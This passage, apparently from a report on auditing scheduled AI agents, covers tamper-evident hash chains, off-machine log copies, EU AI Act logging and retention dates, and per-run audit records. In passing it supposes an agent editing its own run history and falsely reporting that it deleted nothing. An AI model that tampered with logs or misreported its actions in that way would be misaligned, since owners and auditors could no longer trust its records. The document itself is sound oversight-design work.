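AS 1105 and the appendix on automated systems in PCAOB's *AS 2110* cover job scheduling indirectly, through general controls over information technology, without naming it. The risks in the appendix include unauthorised changes to programs, staff with more access than their duties need, inappropriate manual intervention and loss of data. For a scheduled agent, the equivalents would be an altered prompt, a job with access to every connected service, an unexplained manual run and an expired run history.

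The Australian standard, AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 315* (2021), is more explicit. It lists controls over who can schedule and start jobs that may affect financial reporting, and controls that monitor whether those jobs ran successfully. An auditor of agents needs evidence on both, since monitoring gives little protection if anyone can add a job to the scheduler.

These standards bind auditors of financial statements, not people checking a personal assistant, but the same reasoning applies. The auditor can also test controls instead of data. If only the scheduler can write to the history and nobody can delete rows early, the auditor has some reason to trust the history. If the agent can run shell commands under the same user account as the scheduler, it may be able to edit the history, so the auditor should test the rows directly.

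### Copies and hash chains

The simplest protection is to send a copy of each record to a machine or account that the agent can't reach. The sending account should be able to add records but not change or delete them. With a nightly copy, an agent or intruder could have almost a day to alter a record before it is copied. Sending each record as the scheduler writes it reduces that to seconds.

A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short code, and it is practically impossible to find a different text with the same code. Each record's code also depends on the code before it:

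hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record number i, hᵢ is its code, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. The chain starts from an agreed value, h₀.

Suppose the chain has one record for each weekday, and on Saturday somebody removes the deletions from Monday's record. Monday's code no longer matches the record. They can calculate a new one, but then Tuesday's code is wrong, and so on through Friday's. A program can easily replace all five codes, so the chain is useful only if the auditor has a code from before the change. If Friday's code was already saved on another machine, the auditor will see that it differs from the new one.

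The saved code protects only the records made before it was saved. If the last code saved was Wednesday's, the intruder could rewrite or remove the records for Thursday and Friday and leave a chain that appears valid, so the system should store the latest code elsewhere at short intervals. Bengio and colleagues mention an IBM framework that ties every agent action to a cryptographic chain of evidence, and they describe the resulting logs as tamper-proof. "Tamper-evident" would be more accurate, since a chain reveals a change but can't prevent it. The chain also can't restore the original records, so the auditor needs the separate copy.

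A hash chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the scheduler wrote no record for Thursday, Friday's record follows Wednesday's in the chain and every check succeeds. The chain can't detect a false record either. If the agent falsely reported on Monday that it had deleted nothing, that report passes the same checks. The auditor can find the missing Thursday record by comparing the records with the schedule, and the false Monday report by comparing it with the mailbox.

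### What the law and the Singapore Consensus expect

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The high-risk category covers certain regulated products and sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. An agent that ranks job applicants every night would probably qualify, but one that summarises its owner's mail normally would not.

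As worded in spring 2026, Article 19 requires providers, which develop a system or put it on the market, to keep logs, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, which use the system. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26* both state that logs under the organisation's control must be kept for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so it may have to be longer.

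These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, applies them from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the regulated products covered by Annex I. The Act will cover a high-risk system already in use by the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. A company planning for these dates should check the amended text of Articles 19 and 26.

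| Record or rule | Minimum or default period |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw, sessions of isolated runs | 24 hours |
| OpenClaw, run history | 7 days, or sooner for frequent jobs |
| Microsoft, Copilot logs | 180 days |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | At least six months |

Six months is 181 to 184 days, so even the 180-day default is slightly too short. A deployer that runs a high-risk job on OpenClaw would have to export its records or change the settings well before the end of the first week.

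Keeping logs for long enough may not be sufficient. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI share high-risk work, logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors don't meet Article 12, because many failures come from unclear roles, delegation or oversight. This is the paper's interpretation of the law, not a ruling. The argument is useful for scheduled work, where people often make their decisions weeks before the run, so a transcript of the run wouldn't show who approved the job or what that person believed they were approving.

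The *2026 Singapore Consensus*, published in July with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, is not law. Its companion report on agents includes an auditability principle, under which authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after its work. Bengio and colleagues ask developers to log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including rejected plans. Developers should also give users a way to inspect what the agent did. Deployers are responsible for protecting the logs and setting up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating system must keep their records consistent.

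The companion report says regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive. That goes further than the rules it quotes, which call for logs and traceability but don't mention tamper-evidence. The principle sets no retention period. Its list of things to log is also based on the agent's actions, so a system could follow it closely and still have no record of a run that never started.

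### How long to keep transcripts

For ordinary text, storage is usually a small part of the cost of keeping transcripts, and most of the cost is in securing and reading them. At about four characters a token, a transcript of 60,000 tokens takes up roughly 240 kilobytes. An hourly job produces 4,368 of these in 26 weeks, or about one gigabyte. Images and large attachments would add to this.

Privacy is a stronger reason to delete transcripts. The mailbox job's transcripts contain messages from people who may not know that an agent reads them, and an intruder who copied the archive would get months of correspondence. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs can become a target because they hold user inputs and sensitive tool parameters. Removing names and addresses reduces the harm, but it can remove evidence, such as the address to which an agent leaked its owner's mail.

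A reasonable compromise is to keep a short record of every occurrence for a year or more and delete most transcripts sooner. At one kilobyte per record, an hourly job produces less than nine megabytes a year. Transcripts should last at least as long as the gap between audits plus the time an audit takes. For monthly audits that take two weeks, that is about 45 days, far longer than OpenClaw's default. The owner should keep the transcripts of any disputed run until the dispute ends, and any legal minimum overrides these periods.

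The owner can delete a transcript and still check the hash chain if the short record contains the transcript's hash instead of its text. If a copy turns up later, the auditor can use the hash to confirm that it is unchanged. Without a copy, though, the auditor can no longer check what the agent read or why it acted.

### The minimum record for each occurrence

Every occurrence should have a record, even if no run started. The middle column shows what Monday's record might look like for the mailbox job. The last column shows Thursday's record if the machine had been off that day.

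| Field | Monday 2 November | Thursday 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Job and due time | Mailbox summary, 14:00 UTC | Mailbox summary, 14:00 UTC |
| Configuration version | Version 3 | Version 4 |
| Trigger | Schedule | Schedule |
| Outcome, or reason for skipping | Finished at 14:04, summary delivered | Skipped, machine off |
| Transcript | Session identifier and hash | None |
| Effects | Identifiers of the posted summary, 48 messages marked as read and 40 deletion requests, 2 of them unconfirmed | None |

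Here the version number shows that somebody changed the job between Monday and Thursday. The number is useful only if the owner also keeps each old version, with its prompt, schedule, model and permissions. For a job that starts after an outside event, the event's identifier and time replace the due time. A manual run has no due time, so its record needs to show who requested it and when.

The scheduler should create the record before the run starts and complete it afterwards, so that a crash leaves an unfinished record instead of none. Hermes Agent's ledger comes close to this for recurring jobs, but OpenClaw's run history leaves out some missed runs.

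An owner can fill that gap with a small script on another machine. Each morning, the script uses a copy of the job's settings to list the day's scheduled runs and creates an empty record for each. It fills in each record from the run history when the run finishes. On Thursday, the 9:00 record would still be empty at 9:30, and the script could alert the owner while the machine's logs were fresh.
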